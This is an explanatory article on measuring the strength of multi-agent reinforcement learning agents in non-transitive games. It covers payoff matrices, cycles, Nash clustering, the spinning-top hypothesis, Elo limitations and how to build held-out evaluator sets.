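# Evaluating multi-agent reinforcement learning agents in non-transitive games: held-out evaluators and Elo ratings

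## Why an agent that plays against others has no fixed score

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a numerical reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that turns observations into actions, to increase later rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents share one environment as teammates, opponents or both. Researchers have used it to train strong players of Go, StarCraft II and many other games. Such a player is harder to evaluate than an agent that acts alone, because its results depend on which agents it plays with or against.

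An agent that performs a task alone has a score of its own. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines the agent's goal as maximising the expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less. Two agents that attempt the same task alone can be ranked by their average reward. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) had simulated humanoids practise shooting alone, with three touches to score, and kept the policy that scored most often.

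In a match, the reward might be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, but the average reward means little without knowing who the opponents were. An agent that wins 90% of its matches may be excellent, or it may have played poor opponents. Its win rate can also fall even if its policy stays the same, because its opponents have improved. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019) describe the problem in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*: "we want agents to increase in strength, but against whom is unclear." The same problem arises with language models that play strategic games. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) reports that a model's competence depends on its opponent, which a benchmark with one correct answer per question cannot capture.

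### Payoffs, cycles and equilibria

The natural record of who beats whom is a payoff matrix, a table of each agent's expected result against every other agent. For three agents that always play rock, always play paper and always play scissors, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth half, it looks like this (each row holds the scores of the agent named on the left):

| | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
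| Rock | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Paper | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Scissors | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A set of agents is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. One can then rank the agents from worst to best. Paper beats rock, scissors beats paper, and rock beats scissors, so these three are non-transitive, or cyclic, and have no such ranking.

Cycles also occur among serious game-playing programs. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) reports one among three Go programs. Two were versions of AlphaGo, one with a value network, which estimates who is winning, and the other with a policy network, which proposes moves. The value-network version beat the policy-network version in 70% of games. The policy-network version beat the third program, Zen, in every game, and Zen beat the value-network version in 60% of games.

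Most games mix the two patterns. In *Open-ended Learning*, Balduzzi and colleagues make this precise for symmetric zero-sum games, in which both sides have the same options and one side's gain is the other's loss. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus one half. They call a game transitive if each agent v has a rating f(v) such that φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w), which is stricter than the everyday definition. A game is purely cyclic if every agent's φ averages to zero over all opponents, so that wins against some cancel losses to others. They prove that every symmetric zero-sum game is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. The choice of opponent affects which agent comes out best only through the cyclic part.

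In game theory, a best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. Paper is the best response to rock, and also to an opponent who tosses a coin between rock and paper, since it wins half of those games and draws the rest. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. These strategies may choose moves at random. In the equilibrium of rock-paper-scissors, each player picks each move at random a third of the time. Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against an agent, compared with equilibrium play. An agent that always plays rock is maximally exploitable because paper always beats it, while the equilibrium mixture has an exploitability of zero.

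An unexploitable agent does not necessarily get the best results, though. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the equilibrium mixture averages 0.5, while paper would score 1. Matches between equilibrium players are also uninformative because, as *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* points out, once models come close to equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, none can outperform another and their results look alike.

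Many of the best-known game-playing agents learned by self-play, which means training against current or past copies of themselves. This keeps the opponent close to the learner's level. An agent that plays a much weaker opponent wins nearly every game and learns almost nothing. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games with perfect information, such as Go, where both players see everything. In games with hidden information, such as poker, or where the players' interests are not strictly opposed, self-play can cycle and leave the agent easy to exploit. Even the convergence result applies only to the end point of training. The three programs above formed a cycle in Go, which would have been impossible if any of them had been playing at equilibrium.

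### A learner that goes round in circles

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which describes the company's StarCraft II agent, uses rock-paper-scissors to explain what can go wrong. Suppose a learner starts by always playing rock, and at each step trains until it beats its latest checkpoint (a copy saved during training). Paper beats rock, so the next checkpoint always plays paper. The one after that plays scissors, and the next plays rock again.

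Suppose an agent learns rock-paper-scissors by self-play, moving from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each checkpoint beats its predecessor in every game, so the win rate against the previous version stays at 100% throughout training, which looks like steady improvement. Against a fixed set of one rock, one paper and one scissors player, however, every checkpoint gets the same score. The rock checkpoint draws with rock, loses to paper and beats scissors, which gives (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, and the paper and scissors checkpoints also score 0.5. After three rounds the agent is back at its original policy, having forgotten at each step how to beat an opponent it could beat before. DeepMind describes such an agent as "chasing its tail". In *Open-ended Learning*, Balduzzi and colleagues point out that self-play assumes an agent that beats its latest version also beats all the earlier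 ones, which holds only if the game is transitive.

Pure rock-paper-scissors is an extreme case because it has no skill to acquire. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people like to play have levels of skill and a variety of styles at each level, a structure they compare to a spinning top. In such games, two equally skilled players can have a lopsided record because one's style counters the other's.

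A small change to the example shows what this does to measurement. Give each checkpoint a skill number that rises by 1 at every step, along with its style of rock, paper or scissors, and let the chance of winning be

0.5 + 0.05 × (difference in skill) + 0.3 × (style),

where the style term is +1 for the style that wins the pairing, −1 for the one that loses it and 0 if both are the same. The fixed trio now consists of beginners with skill 0, one of each style.

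| Checkpoint | Skill | Style | Against previous checkpoint | Against beginner rock alone | Average against the trio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Rock | – | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | Paper | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 2 | Scissors | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 3 | Rock | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 4 | Paper | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.70 |

The learner improves by five percentage points a step, and the trio average rises by exactly that amount because the effects of the three styles cancel out. The scores in the previous-checkpoint column overstate the gain and would be 0.80 even if skill never rose. The results against beginner rock alone jump up and down, and someone comparing checkpoints 1 and 2 would think that training had made the agent much worse.

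The average also hides losing matchups. Checkpoint 4 is four skill steps above beginner scissors but wins only 40% of their games (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.3). Skill outweighs style in every pairing only when the skill gap exceeds six steps. A rating such as Elo gives each agent a single number, which can represent the skill term but not the style term.

### Why the usual yardsticks fall short

An agent's training reward is the easiest thing to plot, but in self-play it is a very poor measure of progress because the opponent improves at the same rate. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), on agents that learned to play hide-and-seek, notes that one cannot tell from a reward curve whether agents are improving evenly or have stopped improving. *PyTAG* (2024), on tabletop games, found self-play win rates close to 50% in most of its games. In noughts and crosses, the win rate fell almost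 to zero as the agents improved, because competent players draw.

An agent's win rate against its training partner can stay flat while its play against another opponent gets much worse. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents against each other in a game of claiming tiles on a ten-by-ten grid, and also tested one of them against an opponent that moved at random. That agent won 73.5% of the test games after 8,000 episodes but only 21.6% after 12,000, while its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% throughout. In another run, with unscaled inputs, the agent won 97 to 100% of recent games against its partner but later won only 12.6% against the random opponent.

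The two agents in the collapsed pair had only adapted to each other. Singh describes them as a Nash equilibrium between two specialists, which cannot be right because an equilibrium strategy in a symmetric zero-sum game at least breaks even on average against any opponent, including a random player.

These are single runs in a toy game, and the failure is probably less severe in other settings. When Singh replaced the partner with the random player in a fifth of training episodes, the average win rate against that player rose to 77.1% over ten runs, and self-play results did correlate moderately with that win rate across the runs (r = 0.47). But the agent had now trained against the random player, so the 77.1% no longer measures how it performs against an opponent it has not met.

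Testing an agent against its previous checkpoint has the defect shown in the rock-paper-scissors example. Testing it against every earlier checkpoint is better because this exposes forgetting. In the skill-and-style example, checkpoint 4 loses 70% of its games to checkpoint 2. But this still tests the agent only against styles that arose during its own training.

A built-in computer opponent does not change, but an agent can learn that opponent's weaknesses instead of learning the game. *StarCraft+* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes this complaint about multi-agent benchmarks generally. One example is the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a popular set of small battles between squads of units. Its creators described the opponent as StarCraft II's own AI at the "very difficult" setting, but *SMAClite* (2023) reports that changing the difficulty setting in three of the battles did not change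 the enemy's behaviour. The enemy units apparently follow a single scripted order to advance on a point and attack whatever they meet.

*SMAC-Hard* (Deng, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes how agents exploit a flaw in the standard opponent. Its units sometimes get stuck at their destination, and the agents learn to hide first and then pick them off one by one. Nearly every algorithm the paper considers approaches a 100% win rate against this opponent. When agents trained against it with four algorithms faced rewritten opponents that switch between strategies, all four scored zero on 12 of 23 maps.

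Some of that drop could be because the new opponents are stronger. On one map, where two marines face a zealot, agents trained against the new opponent also won no games. On the MMM map, however, the algorithm QMIX won about 99% of its games when it trained against the new opponents and 0% when it trained only against the old one. The new opponents on that map were therefore beatable, but what the agents had learned against the old one did not work against them. Win rates fell least on maps where a few ranged units must keep retreating and shooting to survive, a technique that works against almost any version of the enemy. One algorithm still won 86% of its games on such a map.

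Human players provide a more varied test where they can take part. AlphaStar played anonymously on the official StarCraft II server and ranked above 99.8% of active players, according to DeepMind, although one of the professionals quoted in the same announcement could still spot weaknesses in its play. The humanoid footballers could not be tested against people because each body has 56 degrees of freedom, and Liu and colleagues saw no natural way for a person to control one.

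### What an evaluation can answer

Evaluators therefore have to replace the question "How good is this agent?" with narrower ones. The easiest to answer is whether one agent is stronger than another on average against a stated group of opponents. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of 1,000-round matches among 43 programs, mostly from two old programming competitions. Programs gained a point for each round they won and lost a point for each round they lost. A player that always chose rock averaged −610 per match, and one that chose at random averaged 0. The top program, Greenberg, averaged +288 by predicting its opponents' moves. That average depends on the pool, which includes some deliberately weak programs. Against purely random players, Greenberg and the rock player would both average about zero.

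Measuring whether an agent has become stronger requires testing it against the same opponents both times. Even then, "stronger" can mean a higher average result or better results against every opponent. Checkpoint 4 in the table above has a higher average than checkpoint 2 but does no better against at least one opponent.

The most demanding test of an agent is how badly any opponent can beat it, and this test can reverse a ranking by averages. In the same pool of 43 programs, Phasenbott averaged 232 points a match and Biopic 196, but Phasenbott lost 112 points a match to its worst opponent and Biopic lost only 37. These worst cases are lower bounds on exploitability, since a more damaging opponent may exist outside the pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program separately, the programs' worst losses to them averaged 420 points, compared with 316 for the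 worst opponents already in the pool.

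## Finding out how cyclic a game is

If the agents being evaluated rarely form cycles, a few opponents of known strength are enough to place a new agent, but if cycles are common, the opponents also have to cover the main styles of play. "Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" (Czarnecki et al.) proposes a hypothesis about where in a game the cycles lie and a method for finding them.

The height of the spinning top represents strength, and its width represents the amount of cycling among strategies of about that strength. (A strategy is a complete plan of play, so any fixed agent counts as one.) The bottom tip is narrow because there are few ways to lose to nearly every other strategy. The middle is wide because mediocre strategies beat some opponents and lose to others in many different patterns. The width shrinks again near the upper end because very strong players have few weaknesses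 that a particular style can exploit. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game with this shape a game of skill.

### Why long cycles must exist

The proof that there are cycles in the middle uses an odd construction in which players communicate through their moves. Each strategy has an identity number and a copy of the same table, which lists who is supposed to beat whom. It encodes its number in its opening moves, reads the opponent's number from the opponent's moves, and looks up the result. The two players then cooperate to produce that result. Since the table can contain any set of results, it can contain a cycle through every strategy on the list.

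How long the list can be depends on how much the players can communicate before a win or a loss becomes impossible. Czarnecki and colleagues call a game n-bit communicative if each player can send n bits of information before that point. In such a game, every table of wins, draws and losses among up to 2ⁿ strategies matches the results among some set of strategies in the game.

Rock-paper-scissors allows zero bits, because the only move decides the game. Noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) allows 5.58 bits. Since 2 to the power 5.58 is a little under 48, any 47-by-47 table of wins and losses can be produced by some set of 47 noughts and crosses strategies. In Go, each player can fill 180 points on one half of the board, and the order in which a player places the stones can encode more than 1,000 bits. The player who is meant to lose then resigns. Go therefore contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰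 strategies. For ten minutes of StarCraft or a similar video game, at 60 small movements a second, the bound is 36,000 bits.

Nobody plays like this in practice, because the strategies in the proof lose games on purpose, and a training method that rewards winning would be unlikely to produce them. The proof shows that a great many cycles exist but, as Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge, it does not show that they become rarer at the highest and lowest skill levels, as the spinning-top shape implies. Cycling depends on the set of agents as well as on the rules, so an evaluator has to measure the agents at hand. Go contains an extremely long cycle, for example, yet a dozen strong Go programs might still fall into a good ranking.

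### Sorting strategies into clusters

Nash clustering is the method that Czarnecki and colleagues propose for this. It takes a payoff matrix, finds the Nash equilibrium, puts every strategy that the equilibrium uses into the top cluster, removes those strategies, and starts again with the rest. Take five strategies, with +1 for a win and −1 for a loss:

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
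| A | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| C | −1 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| D | −1 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| E | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

1. A beats everyone, so at equilibrium both players always choose A. The top cluster is A alone.
2. Without A, the game is rock-paper-scissors with one hopeless extra option. B beats C, C beats D, D beats B, and E loses to all three. The equilibrium plays B, C and D a third of the time each, and these three make up the next cluster.
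3. Only E remains, and it forms the bottom cluster.

The cluster sizes are 1, 3 and 1, which form a very small spinning top. A cluster's place in the order gives its strength, and its size gives the amount of cycling at that strength. Some payoff matrices have several equilibria, which could lead to different clusterings, so Czarnecki and colleagues always use the maximum-entropy equilibrium, which is unique and spreads its choices most evenly.

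The order holds between whole clusters, but a member of a higher cluster can still lose to a member of a lower one. Relative population performance, a measure named by Balduzzi and colleagues, compares two groups of agents by the expected result when each group mixes its members in the best way against the other. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that a higher cluster never has a negative result against a lower one on this measure. If E beat B in the table above but still lost to A, C and D, it would beat a member of the cluster above it. But it would win only a third of its games against an even mixture of B, C and D and lose the rest, so the equilibrium would still leave it out and the clusters would stay the same.

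Their Theorem 3 matters most for measurement. If a training population includes a complete cluster, any new strategy that beats every member of the population must belong to a higher cluster. If the new strategy belonged to a lower cluster, a player limited to that cluster could use it in every game and win, whichever member of the complete cluster the opponent chose. This would contradict the ordering just described. The new strategy can't belong to the complete cluster either, because it would then have to beat itself.

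The same reasoning works if the complete cluster is a set of evaluators instead of a training population. An agent that beats B, C and D has made real progress, whereas one that beats only B may be E.

The theorem applies to clusters computed from the complete game, including the new strategy, but an evaluator can only cluster the agents they have. Suppose the pool contains a rock player and a scissors player. Rock wins, so rock forms the top cluster and scissors the one below. A new paper player then beats the whole top cluster, but when all three are clustered again, they fall into a single cluster, so paper has made no progress. Anyone who uses this test should therefore recompute the clusters with the new agent included, and should treat the result as provisional as long as the pool may be missing a style of play.

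### The experiments

Even small games have far too many strategies to list. Czarnecki and colleagues estimated that noughts and crosses has about 10⁵⁶⁷, counting only those that behave differently. They therefore sampled strategies from eight small board games, including Connect Four, Hex on a 3-by-3 board and Go on 3-by-3 and 4-by-4 boards, by building 2,000 agents for each game from standard search programs. Most of these agents searched up to nine moves ahead and chose at random when the search ran out. Others estimated the value of moves from 10, 100 or 1,000 simulated games. To cover the lowest skill levels, they also included agents that searched for ways to lose. They used 50 random seeds for each setting so that agents with the same search depth would play differently.

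Each pair of agents played two games, with each agent moving first once. Two games were enough because a fixed seed makes an agent's play repeatable. The researchers removed agents with identical results, which left roughly 1,000 per game. Their ninth case was the payoff matrix of 900 agents from AlphaStar's training.

All nine games showed the predicted shape, with small clusters at both ends and the largest in the middle. In 3-by-3 Go, even the top cluster contained more than one strategy, so the strongest agents in the sample still needed some variety.

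Games that theorists invented for study behaved differently. In the Disc game, each strategy is a point in a circle and beats the points within half a turn to one side of it, so the whole game is one cycle. In Blotto, two players each divide 10 units among 5 fields, and whoever places more units on a field takes it. Blotto's clusters kept growing as strategies got stronger, because a strong player has to hide which fields get the most units and so must mix over more arrangements. Kuhn poker, a three-card game, looked similar. Cycles therefore may not fade as agents improve in a game that rewards bluffing or concealment.

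Czarnecki and colleagues also tested how many opponents a learner needs. They started a population with the k weakest agents in the sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with an agent that beat the population on average. If several agents qualified, they chose the weakest to prevent the learner from succeeding by a lucky jump. Small populations cycled, and larger ones reached higher levels before getting stuck in cycles. Above a critical size, which differed between games, training almost always reached the strongest agents. No population was large enough in the Disc game, while a population of one was enough in a game with results generated from Elo ratings.

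These runs simulate training on a fixed payoff matrix. Each "new" agent came from the existing sample, so no agent learned anything. The runs show why an agent that has faced few opponents may be cycling, but they give no number that applies to another game. Czarnecki and colleagues say that nobody can find the required size without searching the entire game.

### Does the shape come from the game or the sample?

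NeurIPS accepted the paper by Czarnecki and colleagues for its novel perspective, but the meta-review called it "a borderline paper" and one referee still thought it was not ready. For an evaluator, the main weakness is that the researchers chose which agents to include. The bottom of the spinning top exists partly because they built agents that try to lose, and few training runs contain such agents.

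The StarCraft data have the opposite problem, since nobody designed that sample. The plot narrows at the bottom even though no AlphaStar agent tried to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues explain that later agents trained to beat the earliest ones, which never trained to defend themselves and so look as if they were made to lose. They conclude that the plot describes AlphaStar's agents more than it describes StarCraft, and that a more even sample would probably have no narrow lower end. Any evaluator who clusters the checkpoints of a single training run will face the same distortion.

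How cyclic a game looks also depends on the range of strength among the sampled agents, so the same game can look transitive in one sample and cyclic in another. Strang, Abbott and Thomas (2020), in *The Network HHD*, studied models in which results depend on the competitors' traits. They showed that cycles become less common as an agent's performance against one opponent becomes a better guide to its performance against another. It is a very good guide in a pool that runs from random movers to experts, because the experts beat almost everyone, but it may be a poor one among agents of nearly equal strength.

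Chance also produces cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues added random noise to each pair's payoff in a perfectly transitive game based on Elo ratings, and the clusters grew considerably. They also built a random game in which the payoff between two strategies is the difference in their skill plus a random number for that pair. This game still looks like a spinning top, although it has no styles of play. Most of its strategies have close to average skill, and a small random number can reverse the result between two that are nearly equal. The strongest and weakest strategies have few near-equals, all on one side of them in skill, so they are in fewer cycles.

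This random game is meant as a model of a game of skill. When payoffs are estimated from a limited number of matches, the error in each estimate acts like the game's random number, so one would expect a bulge in the middle from noise alone. This objection applies to results from human players or from agents that choose moves at random, but not to the board game results, because repeatable agents leave no match noise.

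Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, show how much noise can affect whether a game looks cyclic. They tested whether the largest pattern in the results was a ranking or a cycle, using 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess and 1.7 million StarCraft games from tournaments. In chess, the answer depended on the minimum number of games per pair, and the pattern was fully transitive when they kept only pairs with more than 80 games. In StarCraft, the pattern was less clearly transitive, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

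Raising the threshold reduces noise, but it also narrows the data to people who play each other often. Since these were all strong players, a transitive result fits the spinning top model, which predicts few cycles at high skill levels.

### Human chess and Xiangqi

Two studies have looked for the full spinning-top shape in human play. In *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess*, Sanjaya, Wang and Yang (2022) used more than a billion games from the chess servers Lichess and FICS. They grouped players into rating bands, treated each band as one strategy, and computed each band's payoff against every other. Both Nash clustering and a count of three-way cycles showed this shape. They also report that players find it harder to improve at the ratings where cycles are most common, and that more cyclic regions require larger training populations.

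In *JiangJun*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used the same approach on Xiangqi, or Chinese chess, with just over 10,000 games from the PlayOK website. Cycles were most common among bands that won between 40% and 60% of their games, and became rarer as win rates rose above or fell below that range.

Both studies are weaker than they look because some bands never met, and both teams filled those gaps with the results that Elo ratings predict. Hamilton, Kalenkova and Roughan (2024), in *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity*, explain why one cannot measure cycles this way. Elo assumes that the players are transitive, so a matrix that contains Elo predictions is partly transitive by assumption. Sanjaya and colleagues mention a milder problem, that Lichess uses a rating system with a slightly different formula from Elo's.

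The filled gaps probably lie mostly between very strong and very weak players, where nobody expects a cycle anyway.

Treating a whole band as one strategy is the bigger difficulty. Any cycle among bands requires a lower-rated band to beat a higher-rated one on average, which is unexpected when the ratings come from the same kind of games. Sampling error between neighbouring bands is a more likely cause of at least some of these cycles than real non-transitivity, particularly in Xiangqi. Ten thousand games spread over, say, 50 bands would leave about eight games for each pair of bands.

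Li and colleagues also report a cycle among three checkpoints of a Xiangqi agent that learned by self-play. Each pair played at least 100 games. The black checkpoint beat red 62% of the time, red beat blue 54%, and blue beat black 63%. (The text of the paper gives the last result as red beating black, which contradicts the first, so "red" should presumably be "blue".) The 54% is the weakest evidence for the cycle. If red and blue were equally strong, red would still win 54 or more of 100 games without draws almost a quarter of the time.

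*Modeling cyclicality and intransitivity in paired comparisons data* (2024) tests all three results together by adding up the margins around the loop, here 0.12 + 0.04 + 0.13 = 0.29. If each margin were just a difference between two ratings, the true sum would be zero. With 100 games a pair, the standard error is about 0.087, so 0.29 is more than three standard errors away. Ratings alone therefore do not explain these results. The true relation could still be transitive, though. If blue in fact beats red 51% of the time, the order is blue, black, red. How the triple was chosen also matters, because twenty checkpoints contain 1,140 triples, and chance alone would give about one of them a sum this extreme.

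### Counting cycles in one's own agents

To count the three-agent cycles in a set of agents, a researcher can have every agent play every other and record the results in a matrix A, with a 1 wherever the row agent beats the column agent on average and a 0 everywhere else. Multiplying A by itself twice gives A³, whose diagonal entries are the numbers of three-agent cycles that pass through each agent. The sum of the diagonal divided by three is the total number of these cycles.

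The five checkpoints from the skill-and-style example in the previous section make a good test case:

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Cycles through it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Checkpoint 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Checkpoint 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

The last column adds up to 12, so there are four cycles among the ten possible triples. Five agents can form at most five.

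If there are no draws, it is enough to look for cycles of three agents. As *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) explains, every longer cycle then contains a cycle of three, so if there are no cycles of three, the agents are transitive. With draws, a longer cycle may not contain a cycle of three. For example, if A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, while A draws with C and B draws with D, the four agents form a cycle but no three of them do.

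Noise in match results can make three agents appear to form a cycle when none exists, so the next step is to estimate how many false cycles to expect. The table below gives the chance of a false cycle for three equal agents and for a transitive trio in which A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 55% and A beats C 60%.

| Games per pair | Three equal agents | Transitive trio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 24% |
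| 11 | 25% | 20% |
| 101 | 25% | 4% |
| 1,001 | 25% | almost 0% |

Playing more games removes the false cycles in the transitive trio but not those among equally strong agents, because one agent in each pair always finishes slightly ahead by chance. A pool of near-identical checkpoints will therefore show many cycles no matter how many games they play.

A suitable baseline accounts for differences in strength. It fits one rating to each agent, uses the ratings to predict every pairing, simulates the round robin a thousand times with the real number of games per pair, and counts the cycles each time. If the real count is well above the simulated counts, noise is a poor explanation. Comparing counts from pools of different sizes is not a safe substitute. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that among n equally spaced players the expected number of false cycles grows in proportion to n, while the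 largest possible number grows with n³. A bigger pool of this kind therefore has a smaller percentage of the possible cycles and looks more transitive, even if its matches are just as noisy.

The simulation can make a strongly cyclic game look like noise. If pure rock, paper and scissors players beat each other 100 games to nil, all three get the same rating. The simulation then treats them as equals and produces a cycle a quarter of the time, so the real cycle looks unremarkable, even though its margins are far too large to be noise. One remedy is to add up the margins around each loop, as in the Xiangqi example. Another is to split the games into two halves and count only the cycles that appear in both halves in the same direction. Three equal agents pass that test once in 32 tries on average, while the rock, paper and scissors players pass it every time.

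A count of cycles alone also doesn't show whether training is making progress. The five checkpoints have four of their five possible cycles, but Nash clustering, which takes the size of the wins into account, puts checkpoints 2, 3 and 4 in the top cluster, checkpoint 1 below them and checkpoint 0 at the bottom. The learner was improving, and its last three versions differ more in style than in strength.

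## Building a set of held-out evaluators

Researchers set some frozen agents aside as held-out evaluators so that an agent faces the same opponents at every measurement. No agent trains against these evaluators. Similarly, image recognition researchers keep test pictures out of training so that a model cannot score well by memorising them.

### The humanoid football evaluators

A good example is the study of simulated humanoid footballers that Liu and colleagues published in *Science Robotics* in August 2022, after a first version in 2021. The game is two-a-side, and in training both members of a team are copies of the same player. Liu and colleagues trained three separate populations of 16 players for about six weeks each. At regular intervals, every player played 64 matches against a set of 13 evaluators and received an Elo rating from the results.

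The 13 evaluators differ in skill and behaviour. An appendix gives their payoff matrix against one another and statistics on how each plays, such as the share of its ball touches that are passes of at least 5 metres. The weakest, evaluator_12, moves at random and never plays the ball, so its passing figure is blank. It is useful at the very start of training, when being able to get up and reach the ball is already progress.

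The same 13 evaluators were the standard opponents for studying the players' behaviour. At 16 points in training, the top three players of a population each played 100 games of 90 seconds against them. By the end of training, about 6% of touches were passes, and about 40% of those passes travelled more than 10 metres. The players' positioning also improved, according to a measure from human football analysis that is high when a pass reaches a teammate where a goal is likely.

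Liu and colleagues also set up a five-second test in which one player has the ball deep in its own half, a teammate waits on one wing, and two randomly chosen evaluators defend. The player kicked the ball towards the teammate's side less than half of the time early in training and 60% of the time by the end.

Fixed opponents matter for these statistics because passing depends on how hard the defenders press. If the defenders had improved during training, a fall in completed passes could mean either worse passing or better defending. But the best players beat these evaluators easily for most of the run, so the figures may not hold for matches between equally strong players.

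The paper calls the 13 evaluators "pre-trained" but doesn't give their training method, reward or training time, or explain why these 13 were chosen, so a reader cannot judge how closely they are related to the players. All three populations used the same motor module, a network that learned from recordings of human footballers how to turn an intended motion into joint movements. If the evaluators used it too, they moved in much the same way as the players' training partners.

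### Where evaluators can come from

Old checkpoints are the easiest evaluators to obtain, and they cover a range of strengths. However, a checkpoint from the run under test is not properly held out, because the learner trained against it or similar checkpoints. Checkpoints from another run avoid that problem, but if both runs use the same method and reward, they may converge on the same style of play.

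Agents trained with other rewards are more varied. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, made most of their test opponents this way. Melting Pot is a suite of small video games for two to sixteen players, some competitive, some cooperative and many a mix of both. Agents may train in each game world without a time limit, but they meet the "background population", a group of frozen bots, only in the test.

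To make a bot, the designer decides how it should behave, then chooses a reward that produces this behaviour. In Clean Up, for example, players pick berries that stop growing if nobody cleans the river, and one bot cleans only when others do. When a behaviour was too complicated for a single reward, the designers trained several simple behaviours and joined them with a short program. In a game based on rock-paper-scissors, they trained specialists in each of the three choices alongside "free" bots that received the game's ordinary reward, so the specialists learned to deal with opponents like those they would meet in the test.

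Liu and colleagues' experiments show how much a change in training can alter playing style. When they left out the drills that normally preceded match training, players in two of the three populations learned to cross the pitch by rolling, and those in the third learned to fall on the ball and hit it with their hands. They all played badly, but in styles that nobody would have thought to script.

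Scripted bots are easy to understand, and a programmer can give them a style that training is unlikely to produce. Most of the 43 rock-paper-scissors programs that Lanctot and colleagues used are scripted. Competition entrants, mostly working independently, wrote 25 of the 43, and the other 18 were seed bots in the first competition. One seed bot plays a sequence derived from the digits of pi, and another was written only to beat a third. In a complicated game, however, scripted bots are often weak and have flaws that agents learn to exploit, such as StarCraft units getting stuck at their destination.

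Search programs give the finest control over strength, because letting them look further ahead makes them stronger, as Czarnecki and colleagues did in their board games. They need a fast simulator and a manageable number of options at each step, so they are a poor fit for the humanoid footballers, whose many joints can move in too many combinations.

Networks that imitate human play can also supply unfamiliar styles, but they need recordings of the game itself. Liu and colleagues had about 105 minutes of footballers' movements without ball tracking, which was enough to train agents to run and turn but not to play a match.

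Most evaluations will need more than one of these sources, since each tends to produce its own kind of player.

### Spreading skill and style

The set should contain an evaluator near the level of every agent it will measure, because lopsided matches carry little information. Suppose an agent improves from winning 50% of its matches against one opponent to winning 60%, which multiplies its odds of winning by 1.5. If its odds grow by the same factor against everyone, as in the Elo model, its win rate against an opponent it already beat 99% of the time rises to only 99.3%. Detecting the rise from 50% to 60% at two standard errors takes about 200 matches before the improvement and 200 after, while detecting the rise from 99% to 99.3% takes about 6,000 before and 6,000 after.

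To check the spread of strength among the evaluators, one can play them against one another and rank them by average result. If every evaluator in the upper part of the ranking beats every one in the lower part nearly every time, there is a gap between the two groups that a checkpoint of intermediate strength may fill.

Each level of skill also needs several styles, because an agent's results against a single style depend heavily on its own.

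Behaviour statistics are a natural first check on style, but the payoff matrix is a better guide, because two footballers can run at different speeds and still beat and lose to the same opponents. Two evaluators are duplicates in style if the difference between their rows in the matrix is nearly constant. In the skill-and-style game from the opening section, a rock player with skill 4 scores 0.2 more than a rock player with skill 0 against every opponent, unless either score has reached 0 or 1, so the two are duplicates in style. A rock player and a paper player of equal skill have the same average, but their styles differ, since paper does better by 0.3 against rock and against paper, and worse by 0.6 against scissors. The opponents in this comparison should include agents from outside the set, since the 13 evaluators may not include an opponent that reveals the difference between two of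 them.

Labels are a poor substitute for this check. The benchmark in Deng, Xu and colleagues' *Population-dependent agent performance in non-transitive games* (2026) has 54 agents that play 500-round matches of rock-paper-scissors. The agents are of 18 types, usually with three variants of each. In the full ranking in the *Supplementary Information*, the three variants of one recurrent network take places 1 to 3, those of another 4 to 6, and those of an actor-critic agent 7 to 9. The last three places all belong to one kind of decision-tree model. This pattern suggests that many of the variants are near-copies, although agents with equal averages can have different styles of play.

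Another type in the same benchmark groups together three hand-written rules that have little in common. One repeats its move after a win, one changes its move after a win, and one cycles through rock, paper and scissors regardless of the result. Anyone who counts types would treat these three as one style.

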